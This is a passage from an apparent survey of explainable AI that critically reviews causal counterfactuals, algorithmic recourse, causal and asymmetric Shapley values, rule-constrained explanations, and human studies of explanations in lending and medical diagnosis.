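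The researchers tested the methods on census data, keeping only low-income people over 35 and high-income people under 45. With this selection, an explanation could easily suggest becoming younger as a way to reach a high income. One rule required that age not decrease, and another required that any increase in education come with an increase in age. The autoencoder method of Dhurandhar and co-authors, which is designed to stay close to the data, scored about 40% on these rules, and all three new versions scored higher. On an artificial dataset with a similar rule, the autoencoder method scored zero. With 100 labelled examples, the version that learns from labels kept age from decreasing in nearly 80% of cases.

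This is good evidence that data density can't replace causal knowledge. It is weaker evidence about which version is best, because the version that scored highest on the census data directly optimises for the rules used to compute the score.

### Actions whose effects spread

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, search for an action instead of an altered person. An action is an intervention: it sets one or more features, and the graph determines what happens to the others. If the person doesn't act on feature i, its new value is

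x′_i = x_i + f_i(new values of its causes) − f_i(old values of its causes)

Each person therefore keeps their own departure from the average, and the man of 50 who gains a master's becomes 52.

A counterfactual and an intervention can lead to different advice. Suppose a model with two features approves anyone for whom three times the years of education, minus age, is at least 22. Our applicant has 16 years of education and is 32, so she scores 16. In a counterfactual that keeps her age fixed, she needs two more years of education, since 3 × 18 − 32 = 22. But after two years of study she is 34, her score is 20, and the bank refuses her again. The intervention includes the added age, so it requires three years of study, which gives 3 × 19 − 35 = 22.

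In an example from Karimi and colleagues, the counterfactual changes are larger than the person needs to make. A person has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, and the model approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals have a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. However, people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the two increases together are enough for approval.

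The paper proves that making the changes a counterfactual suggests generally leads to the predicted point only if the changed features do not affect others. It also proves that the intervention requiring the least effort never takes more effort than following a counterfactual's advice. In an experiment on German credit data, a 32-year-old man could either wait six years or wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period from 24 months to 22. The second plan, which came from the search for interventions, required 42% less effort. Across 50 people, following counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than intervening for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree.

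The direction of these results follows from the proof, so only their size is new, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that structural equations fitted to the data by linear regression correctly predict the effects of a person's actions. The researchers did not observe anyone carrying out a plan. The second is that the cost of a change can be measured as a share of the feature's range. By that measure, a raise of $10,000 costs about half as much as saving another $5,000, although many employees would say the raise is harder to get.

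The graph also requires a more careful use of the word "immutable". If no action may change a feature, then no action may change its causes either, so declaring age immutable would rule out earning the degree. Karimi and colleagues add a category for features that a person can't set directly but that may change when something else does, such as a credit score. Age belongs in this category too.

A person also has to choose, before the search begins, whether an action replaces a feature's usual causes or adds to them, because the arrows are the same in both cases. Suppose the person with the $75,000 salary receives $2,000 from family. If the method adds the gift to his balance and keeps the link between salary and savings, he then needs a raise of $6,000. If the method instead fixes his balance at $27,000, it cuts that link, and he needs a raise of $15,000.

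This kind of advice is more useful than a plain counterfactual, but it reveals less about the model. The advice to study for three years depends on the model's weights on education and age and on the time a degree takes, and our applicant can't separate their effects.

### Credit that follows the causal order

Causal knowledge can also change a feature attribution. In a variant of the earlier home ownership and insurance example, x1 indicates whether an applicant has a degree and x2 whether she is over 25. The numbers are the same, so the two features agree for 90% of applicants. The model f = x1 approves graduates and ignores age. For a graduate over 25, the conditional Shapley values are again 0.3 for the degree and 0.2 for age.

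Those values are averages over the two orders in which the features can join:

- If the degree joins first, it raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 1, and age adds nothing. The credits are 0.5 and 0.
- If age joins first, it raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9, and the degree adds the rest. The credits are 0.1 for the degree and 0.4 for age.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), by Frye and co-authors, drops the requirement that all orders count equally. The user gives each order π a weight w(π), with weights that add up to 1, and the attribution of feature j is

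φ_j = Σ w(π) · [ v(j and the features before it in π) − v(the features before j in π) ]

where v is the same average prediction as before. Equal weights give ordinary Shapley values. To use causal knowledge, the user gives weight only to orders that put causes before effects. If the degree causes age, the attributions are 0.5 and 0. If age causes the degree, they are 0.1 and 0.4.

The arrow between age and degree can defensibly point either way. Studying takes years, so gaining a degree makes a person older, but people also need to reach a certain age before they have had time to gain one. If a user draws the arrow from degree to age, the explanation gives age no credit. If the user draws it from age to degree, age gets 80% of the credit, even though the model does not use age. The paper also allows the opposite weighting, which puts effects first and so favours immediate causes over root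 causes. Using it swaps the two results without changing the graph.

The method needs very little causal knowledge. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a user who knows only that one feature is a cause of the others can put that feature first and weight all orders of the rest equally. With four features, this leaves 6 of the 24 orders.

*Causal Shapley Values* proposes an alternative, which it describes as a more direct and robust way to use the same knowledge. The method keeps all orders and changes v instead. For the features that have joined, v is the average prediction that would result if someone set those features to the applicant's values. Setting a feature affects its consequences but not its causes. According to the documentation of the *shapr* package, the user must also state whether a hidden common cause explains a link. The table gives both sets of attributions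 for the graduate over 25, with the degree first in each pair.

| Assumed reason for the link | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| The degree causes age | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Age causes the degree | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| A hidden common cause | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0 |

The asymmetric values in the last row treat the two features equally, since neither comes before the other. The causal values assign zero to age, because setting a person's age would not change whether she has a degree. The causal values seem to explain better what produced the prediction. In the middle row, both methods credit age for its effect on the degree, so a regulator who wants to know which inputs the model uses still needs the marginal version.

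### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

Errors in the graph can make advice fail. In the earlier example, the model approves anyone for whom three times education minus age is at least 22. If the arrow from education to age is missing, the method again recommends two years of study, which isn't enough. Mahajan and colleagues use ordinary distance for any feature whose causes they don't know, so their method also misses causal effects on those features.

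The arrow can also be right while the assumed size of the effect is wrong. Suppose our applicant studies part-time, so each year's worth of education takes her two calendar years. She would then be 38 when she finished the recommended three years' worth, and her score would be 57 − 38 = 19. She would need six years' worth, which she would finish at 44.

A reversed arrow in the graph can produce strange advice. If the arrow runs from age to education, so that each year of age adds a year of education, the easiest plan may be to wait three years, because the equations predict that she will have 19 years of education at 35. She would actually still have 16, and her score would have fallen to 13.

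*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, including its equations. It also describes a method that needs only the causal graph and finds actions that work with high probability. In her case, such a method might recommend a fourth year of study as a margin of safety.

If an applicant follows advice and the bank refuses her again, she discovers that the advice was wrong. She can't discover in this way that an attribution relied on a wrong arrow in the causal graph, because nothing she does later can show whether the attribution to age should have been 0 or 0.4.

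### Rules that shorten sufficient explanations

Logical rules suit a more formal type of explanation, called a sufficient explanation. This is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and that no longer does so if any value is removed. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues point out in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that such explanations are often longer than necessary, because the guarantee has to cover combinations of values that never occur.

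Suppose a model approves anyone who has a master's degree and is over 21, and an approved applicant has a master's and is 34. A sufficient explanation must include both facts, since the model would refuse a 15-year-old with a master's. If we add the rule that anyone with a master's is over 21, the explanation no longer has to rule out that case, so the master's alone is sufficient.

The shorter explanation is true of everyone who fits the rule, but it leaves out a condition that the model contains. Suppose another model approves anyone over 21 and ignores education. Under the rule, having a master's is still sufficient for approval, because it implies the right age. The bank could then explain the approval by a feature that its model never uses, much as conditional Shapley values credit such features. Yu and colleagues prove that every sufficient explanation found without rules contains one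 that is sufficient with them. They also note that the reverse doesn't hold, so an explanation found with rules, such as the master's, may not be part of any explanation found without them.

Rules make explanations longer for the opposite question, why the model did not make a different prediction. A contrastive explanation answers this question with a smallest set of features that would have to change for the prediction to change. For the second model, this set is age alone if any combination of feature values is possible. With the rule that nobody under 21 has a master's, it is age and education together. The longer explanation is better here because it describes a person who could exist.

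To find rules automatically, the researchers removed the class labels from a dataset and searched for short if-then statements that held for every record. In census data, for example, being a husband implies being married. Across 62 versions of 24 public datasets, the search found an average of almost 2,000 rules per dataset, each with up to five conditions. The rules were about 99% accurate on held-out data.

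Even rules this accurate can exclude many real people. If each of 2,000 rules fails for 1% of people, the average person breaks 20 of them, and the method treats anyone who breaks even one as impossible. The proofs assume that the applicant obeys the rules, so an applicant who breaks one gets a meaningless explanation. For example, the rules permit no one who is 20 and has a master's degree, so for a real applicant with both, these two values "guarantee" both approval and refusal. Yu and colleagues suggest discarding rules that do poorly on held-out data, which would reduce the problem.

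In the paper's experiments with decision lists, rules substantially shortened sufficient explanations and lengthened contrastive ones. Results were similar for boosted trees and small neural networks. The paper shows the explanation sizes only in plots. Computing one explanation took under a fifth of a second on average, with or without rules.

They also used the rules to check three popular methods: LIME, SHAP and Anchor (which returns a single if-then rule). The table shows the percentage of explanations that were sufficient, before and after the rules excluded impossible counterexamples.

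| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 → 31 | 38 → 61 | 8 → 48 |
| SHAP | 49 → 92 | 73 → 94 | 59 → 95 |
| Anchor | 24 → 74 | 14 → 73 | 7 → 70 |

Both figures are for the same explanations, judged by different standards. The second figure is better if the rules are true, but too favorable if they exclude real people. Even by the second standard, none of the methods was always correct.

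### Expert constraints and learned dependencies

*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) presents DANCE, a method that combines relations between features given by experts with relations learned from data. DANCE stores both as arrows in one graph. It keeps the experts' arrows fixed and learns the missing ones. If a learned arrow conflicts with an expert's arrow, the expert's arrow replaces it.

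Each arrow can carry a linear weight or a table of conditional probabilities. With linear weights, DANCE predicts every feature from its parents in the graph and penalises the average squared gap between the predicted value and the candidate's. Like the loss of Mahajan and colleagues, this penalty pulls a person's values towards typical ones instead of preserving her differences from them. Probability tables can express forbidden combinations, such as a pregnant man. The full loss adds terms for the model's prediction, distance, number of changes and variety among the counterfactuals.

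The researchers compared DANCE with seven other methods on 140 public datasets, using graphs learned entirely from data. DANCE ranked significantly better on plausibility and on the number of features changed, but worse than some methods on variety. However, the plausibility score was the same penalty that DANCE minimises. When the researchers removed the penalty from the search, performance on this score fell by only about a fifth, while variety improved and fewer features changed. The benchmark therefore shows that DANCE can satisfy a learned graph, but it doesn't test whether the graph is right. The paper warns against treating the graph's arrows as causes.

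A case study with an email marketing company used a graph drawn by experts. The model predicted whether a campaign would be of poor quality, with 67% accuracy. DANCE found a change that reversed the prediction for 3,248 of 5,000 poor campaigns. The most common change was a different sending time. For one cosmetics campaign, DANCE suggested removing percentages and emojis from the subject line and sending the email at 8:00 instead of 11:00, which a marketing expert found sensible. The paper does not report whether campaigns that followed such advice reached more readers.

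### PACE and its control

*PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) uses logical rules as hard constraints. The rules list every permitted change, and a logic program generates the candidates that obey them. The method, also called PACE, runs the model on candidates with one change before candidates with more.

The test used census records with five features. Age and sex had to stay the same. Education could move one level up or down, occupation could change according to a list of permitted switches, and weekly hours could change by up to ten. The table shows results for 1,000 people. A method succeeds if it finds a counterfactual that changes the prediction, and plausibility is the share of counterfactuals that satisfy these rules.

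| Method | Success | Features changed | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 1.24 | 100% |
| Generative network (VCNet-style) | 32.5% | 1.37 | 45.2% |
| Latent-space search (C-CHVAE-style) | 53.1% | 1.53 | 17.1% |
| DiCE, a library for diverse counterfactuals | 74.2% | 1.95 | 4.2% |
| Unrestricted random search | 77.8% | 1.67 | 2.7% |

Only PACE had the rules in this comparison, so its lower success and higher plausibility could come from the rules rather than from PACE itself. Iakovets and colleagues therefore added a control in which all methods had the rules. On 200 people, they compared PACE with a random search that drew candidates only from the permitted set. Both methods succeeded for 29.5% of people, changed 1.305 features on average and scored 100% for plausibility. The random search was slightly faster.

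The control shows that the perfect score comes from the rules, not from the way PACE searches. Any method that discards forbidden candidates scores 100%, however bad the rules are, so the score stays the same when the rules change. Permitting longer moves raised the average number of candidates per person from 57 to 925, and exhaustive search succeeded for 83% of people instead of 24%. The extra counterfactuals all count as plausible because the definition of plausibility loosened with the rules. Systematic search did help with larger sets. With about 700 candidates, it succeeded for 77% of people, compared with 67% for a random search limited to 80 draws.

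The rules in this test also give the wrong result on the example at the start of the section. They hold age fixed while education rises, so PACE can recommend a master's without adding the years it takes to earn one, and count the result as fully plausible. They also allow a person with a master's to go back to a bachelor's. Under the rule that Mahajan and colleagues applied to the same census data, every counterfactual in which PACE changes education would be infeasible.

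A more informative, independent measure is the average distance from a counterfactual to its five nearest neighbours in the training data, which was 0.354 for PACE and 0.944 for unrestricted search. This suggests that the rules lead to counterfactuals that describe more ordinary people. However, the rules permit only small steps, so the counterfactuals may look ordinary mainly because they stay close to the real people they started from.

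### Where relations come from and how to check them

Experts who write rules for the same kind of data can disagree. Duong and colleagues consider it infeasible to change occupation without changing education, because education affects the choice of occupation, but PACE permits this change. Which rule is right depends on the occupations involved.

Learning relations from data avoids such disputes but requires other assumptions. Duong and colleagues and Bobek and colleagues both use versions of LiNGAM, a procedure that infers the direction of a causal arrow from the noise. If education causes age, then a regression of age on education leaves errors that are independent of education, while the reverse regression usually doesn't leave independent errors. This works only if the effects are linear, the noise is not normally distributed and the arrows form no loops. Mahajan and colleagues maintain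 that data alone can't reveal causal constraints, and LiNGAM adds these assumptions to the data. A missing arrow allows impossible counterfactuals, and a false or reversed one can exclude good ones.

Ontologies and knowledge graphs are a third source. They store concepts and the links between them, so a rule about degrees can apply to a master's, a doctorate and anything else the graph lists as a degree. Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI*, argue that experts need explanations in terms of such concepts rather than low-level features. In their medical example, a system uses a patient's records to identify insomnia and then applies a clinical guideline to recommend what to do. The paper reports no measurements. One risk of the approach is that a guideline can justify a recommendation even if the model reached it for some other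 reason.

A language model can also propose rules. The chatbots in the experiment by Cappuccio and colleagues only turned stated constraints into code. Asking a chatbot to propose the constraints would save more work, but a false rule may sound as convincing as a true one, so somebody has to check each proposal. To check the rule "anyone with a master's is over 21", we can count the held-out records that break it, as Yu and colleagues do with mined rules. We can also generate counterfactuals under the rule and ask people to label the infeasible ones. Counting can't confirm the direction of a dependence between features, though, because the same records fit both "a degree takes years" and "older people have had time for a degree".

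New rules may also contradict the ones already in use. Rago and Martinez, in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, propose that the response should depend on who supplies the rule and when. While a developer is debugging a model, the new rule takes priority. When a group of experts evaluates a model before release, both the new rule and the old ones may need to be revised. Once the model is in wide use, existing knowledge takes priority, and the system accepts only the part of a new rule that is consistent with that knowledge.

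These revisions change the rules that describe the model but leave the model unchanged, so the rules may stop matching its decisions. Rago and Martinez suggest tracking the share of known cases on which a rule matches the model's decisions. If a rule covers 50 past applicants and matches the model's decision on 45, the share is 0.9. A falling share can indicate that the model needs retraining. Until it is retrained, applicants who read the revised rules learn what the users wanted the model to do, which may differ from what it does.

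## Studies with people

Most of the measurements so far are scores calculated for an explanation by a formula. Even in the tests of KICE, the "user" was a decision tree. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only about 7% of papers on counterfactuals compared methods by testing them with people.

Such tests can measure four outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Our loan applicant might:

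- like the explanation, or trust the bank's model more because of it
- understand it, so that she can say which features mattered
- predict the model, by telling what it would decide about another applicant
- decide well, by choosing a plan that gets her the loan

How closely the last two are connected depends on what the model does. The bank's model makes the decision itself, so if she can predict it, she knows most of what she needs. A model that classifies tumours only gives a doctor advice, and a doctor who could predict all its outputs might still copy its mistakes.

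The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted how many studies found that explanations helped clinicians. Explanations improved understandability in 25 of 33 studies, trust in 24 of 33 and decision-making in 23 of 34, but safety in only 2 of 6. These counts don't measure the size of the effects. The studies typically measured understandability through clarity ratings, structured tasks or usability questionnaires, and a clarity rating is closer to a measure of whether clinicians liked an explanation than of whether they understood it. In one study, what clinicians understood often differed from what they thought they understood.

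### Feeding imaginary aliens

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) found, contrary to their expectation, that people learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

The researchers recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play zookeepers who feed aliens. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack started with 10 aliens and grew or shrank depending on the diet. After every second round, the player saw their last two choices, each with a counterfactual diet that would have worked better.

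More of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only if the diet included one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. The other two plants had no effect. A decision tree trained on data that followed this rule determined the pack's growth, so players who learned to feed the aliens were learning the model.

One group saw the closest counterfactual. The other group saw a counterfactual from the tree's training data, which was the study's measure of plausibility. Suppose a player chose one, two, three, five and zero leaves of plants 1 to 5. The closest better diet might only reduce plant 4 from five leaves to two, while the closest better diet in the training data might change all five amounts.

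After the researchers removed 26 players who failed their quality checks, 40 remained in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

| Measure | Closest | Plausible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the pack in round 12 | Larger | Smaller | 1.10 standard deviations |
| Correct judgements of which plants mattered, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.21 | Not significant |
| Correct judgements of which plants did not, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.18 | Not significant |
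| Average rating for helpfulness | 3.70 | 3.64 | Not significant |
| Average rating for usability | 3.78 | 3.61 | Not significant |

The closest group made better decisions than the plausible group but was no better at naming the plants that mattered. In naming them, the plausible group scored significantly above the 2.5 expected from guessing, but the closest group did not. Both groups liked their feedback about equally, so a questionnaire alone would have shown no difference.

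The advantage appeared late in the game. The groups did not differ significantly over the whole game (p = 0.112), but the gap between them changed significantly from round to round. Kuhl and colleagues also report a gap of 0.69 standard deviations in round 11. Its p-value of 0.012 matches an uncorrected test, and correcting for 12 rounds would raise it to about 0.14. The result therefore depends mostly on the final round, and the researchers call for larger studies to confirm it.

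The result is also hard to generalise. Kuhl and colleagues point out that players new to the game's alien world don't know which diets are normal, so a plausible example can't match anything they already know. A loan applicant, by contrast, would notice that an income of $300,000 with a balance of $4,000 is odd.

The study's data raise a further problem. The full dataset contained every combination of leaves equally often, and the researchers trained the tree on a small sample of it so that the two types of counterfactual would differ. If the sample was random, as it seems to have been, the diets missing from it were as realistic as those in it. The plausible group therefore received examples that were further from their own choices but no more realistic, so the constraint would not have helped even participants who knew a lot about the aliens.

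The experiment therefore measured the disadvantage of moving a counterfactual further away, but could not show whether greater plausibility would make up for it. The disadvantage seems real. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that larger differences are harder to keep in mind, and that a near miss may motivate people to improve. Every change in the game was also possible and independent of the others, so players would not have received impossible advice like "become younger" even without a plausibility constraint.

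### How people correct an image

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals instead of judging them. They gave 42 computer science students a simple tool for drawing and erasing, and 50 handwritten digits from MNIST that a neural network had misclassified. A student might be told that the network had labelled a 5 as a 3, and be asked to edit the image to help the network label it correctly. Half the students were also told to make the smallest possible changes. Another five students edited 30 misclassified doodles of things such as helicopters and pizzas.

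The researchers compared the students' edits with the output of four algorithms: a plain distance search, the autoencoder method of Dhurandhar and co-authors, the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise, and REVISE. The students changed the digits significantly more than the first three algorithms did, and about as much as REVISE. They made smaller edits when told to change as little as possible, but these were still much larger than those of the algorithms that look for small changes.

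The table shows four other measures for the digits. Certainty is the network's average confidence in the new class when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The outlier score is a version of LOF in which higher values mean more typical images. For the last column, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the 50 edited images and compared its accuracy with the accuracy of one trained on 50 real prototypes chosen by MMD-critic.

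| Source of the edit | Certainty | IM1 (lower is better) | Outlier score | Accuracy relative to real prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Autoencoder method | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 46% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50% |

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people make large, meaningful edits that bring an image closer to prototypes of the correct class. A separate measure of how similarly the network represents two images supports this, since the human edits were closer to the prototypes than any algorithm's. For example, when the network mistook a doodle of a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms made almost invisible changes to a few pixels.

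The table supports the conclusion less consistently. Only certainty clearly separates people from all four algorithms. The IM1 values are nearly equal, and people did worse than REVISE and the prototype method on the outlier score.

The comparison also averaged all the students' edits to each image but used a single output from each algorithm. Averaging can't exaggerate the size of the edits, because an average image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average. But it removes individual quirks, so it may have made the human edits look more typical than most of them were.

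The results are evidence against the idea that people naturally explain by making the smallest possible change. They also suggest that a prototype term alone doesn't produce human-like edits, since the search can stop well before reaching the prototype.

But people would not necessarily learn most from the kind of image they draw. The students couldn't see how the network worked, so drawing an unmistakable 5 was the safest way to correct it. Nobody then rated the edits or used them to predict the network's behaviour. The paper says that people "prefer" counterfactuals based on prototypes, but the study only shows that they produce them.

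This also explains how the results can differ from those of the alien game without contradicting them. Everybody knows what a 5 looks like, so the students could use a remembered prototype, which the zookeepers didn't have. The students were also repairing an input, while the zookeepers were learning an unknown rule, and seeing one change at a time helps with that.

An earlier experiment by Cai and co-authors, which Delaney and colleagues review, tested whether prototypes of this kind help. The 1,150 participants drew objects for a program to recognise. When it failed, seeing other people's drawings of the intended object raised participants' ratings of how well they understood the system, but seeing similar drawings from other classes did not. Good examples of a class seem useful, as in the pilot study of MMD-critic, where chosen examples helped people sort animals. However, neither study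 asked people to predict a model's output.

### Explanations in doctors' own terms

Experts already have beliefs that an explanation can match. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' vocabulary. It detects features such as "white lines" or "grey patterns" in a photograph and predicts melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if it finds at least two melanoma features. Otherwise it predicts a harmless mole. The researchers trained the model to use this vocabulary, so the explanations are not purely post-hoc.

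The study had 116 clinicians and three phases. In the first phase, the clinicians diagnosed images without the system's help and chose the features that supported their diagnosis. In the second, they worked with the system's diagnoses, and in the third, with its diagnoses and explanations. The comparison between the first two phases includes 109 of the clinicians.

| Measure | Alone | With diagnoses | With explanations too |
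|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence in own diagnosis | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust in the system, from 1 to 10 | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Adding explanations significantly increased trust and confidence, but not accuracy (p = 0.34). The paper reports increases of 17.5% for trust and 12.3% for confidence, but the averages it gives rose by only about 3.5%. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image. That method exaggerates the overall gain because it counts a rise from 2 to 4 as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only 50%.

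Because clinicians had recorded their own reasons in the first phase, the researchers could test whether sharing the system's reasons increased clinicians' trust in it. Among images where clinician and system made the same diagnosis, the correlation between trust and shared reasons was only 0.087. It was 0.23 for melanomas and slightly negative for moles, perhaps because the system often justified "mole" with a feature that many participants rejected. Trust from the phase without explanations showed no such correlation, so the effect probably isn't just due to easy images producing both trust and agreement. Agreement about the diagnosis mattered much more, with trust averaging 7.55 when clinicians shared the system's diagnosis and 4.80 when they did not.

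The study's results don't show whether the explanations made clinicians miss the system's errors. Clinicians accepted 4.8 percentage points more of the system's wrong diagnoses when they saw explanations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9, so the explanations could have had no effect or a serious one. All participants also saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the increases. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a later eye-tracking study, reports a gain in accuracy, so the earlier null result may not be conclusive.

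Matching "expert knowledge" is also difficult because experts differ, and an explanation that fits one dermatologist's beliefs will often conflict with another's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasons two clinicians gave for the same image overlapped by only 0.28 on average, about the same as the overlap between clinicians and the system (0.27).

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians looked at photographs of faces and classified each person as unaffected or as having one of five genetic conditions. They found the tool's support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had limited impact on their diagnoses.

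### Contradiction as a warning

People may distrust an explanation that contradicts what they believe, sometimes rightly. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) describes how people used a tool that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes. One participant expected the risk to fall as weight fell, but saw it rise, and said they would trust the tool more if it behaved as expected. Another lost confidence because smoking made no difference to the prediction. These are individual participants' comments, not measured effects.

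Both participants had noticed something true about the model. If a developer added a rule that counterfactuals for lower risk may never increase weight, users would no longer see that the model sometimes rewards weight gain, and their trust might recover even though the model had not changed.

People can also wrongly distrust a correct prediction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested models that first detect named concepts in an input and then predict its class from them. The study looked at cases where the predicted class was right but up to two of the displayed concepts were wrong. Each wrong concept reduced participants' odds of classifying the case correctly by 28%. For example, if participants were right 80% of the time with no wrong concepts, they would be right 74% of the time with one and 67% with two. When participants could correct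 the concepts, the errors had almost no effect. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference between the two conditions was only just significant (p = 0.042).

Experts may also follow such a model too often. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who couldn't correct the concepts agreed with the model on 81% of cases, although it was right on about 70%. They must therefore have accepted at least 11 of every 30 wrong predictions. Experts who could correct the concepts initially agreed with the model on 66% of cases.

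### When agreement hides an error

An explanation can reveal an error only to someone who examines it. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician said they might open the explanation if the model's risk estimate seemed wrong, but probably not if it seemed right. This saves time, but the explanation would probably go unopened when clinician and model make the same mistake. Rosenbacke (2025) calls such cases "false confirmation" errors. They may be common if psychologists trust and accept AI recommendations more when these match their own judgement, as *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports.

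The clearest measurements of harm come from *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 257 medical students each worked through 15 cases, choosing among five medications in each. They divided 100 points among the medications, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw a written explanation that applied medical knowledge to the patient's test results.

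Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the model's recommendations were right and lowered it by 4.9 points when they were wrong. Because 73% of the recommendations were right, the average effect was a gain of 3.3 points. More competent students who were appropriately unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when the model was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues attribute this to explanations that sound equally convincing whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Any explanation built from domain knowledge carries this risk, because the knowledge can be correct even when the model's conclusion is wrong. However, the participants were students answering exam questions, not doctors treating patients, and the study didn't vary whether an explanation agreed with their beliefs. The explanations also came from a language model rather than a method that examines the computation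 behind the recommendation.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in written chains of reasoning and asked people to find them. Contradictions and invented facts increased the log-odds of detection by about 2.5, but omissions by only 1.3. People who agreed with a chain and trusted it more also detected fewer errors, though this is a correlation, and missing the errors may have caused the trust. The result for omissions is relevant here because prior knowledge often makes an explanation leave something out. For example, a counterfactual that is not allowed to change an applicant's age can leave out the effect of age without making a false statement that the applicant could notice.

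The timing of an explanation may also matter. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested several types of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians who used a model for diagnosis. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a report on this research, physicians tended to use explanations to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to adopt them. But physicians deferred to the model more when they saw its suggestion before forming a judgement, especially if it came with an explanation from a language model. Asking physicians for their own diagnosis first could reduce this effect, though it wouldn't help when they and the model make the same mistake.

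None of these experiments varied whether the explanation matched people's beliefs independently of whether the model was right. A direct test could give two groups of doctors the same predictions from a model with a known fault, such as reliance on the hospital where a scan was made. One group would see explanations that favour familiar features, as KICE's do, and the other would see explanations without that preference. The researchers could then ask both groups how much they liked the explanations, which features mattered, what the model would predict for new patients, and what diagnosis they would give. If the first group was more satisfied but less likely to find the fault, that would be a reason to avoid the method.
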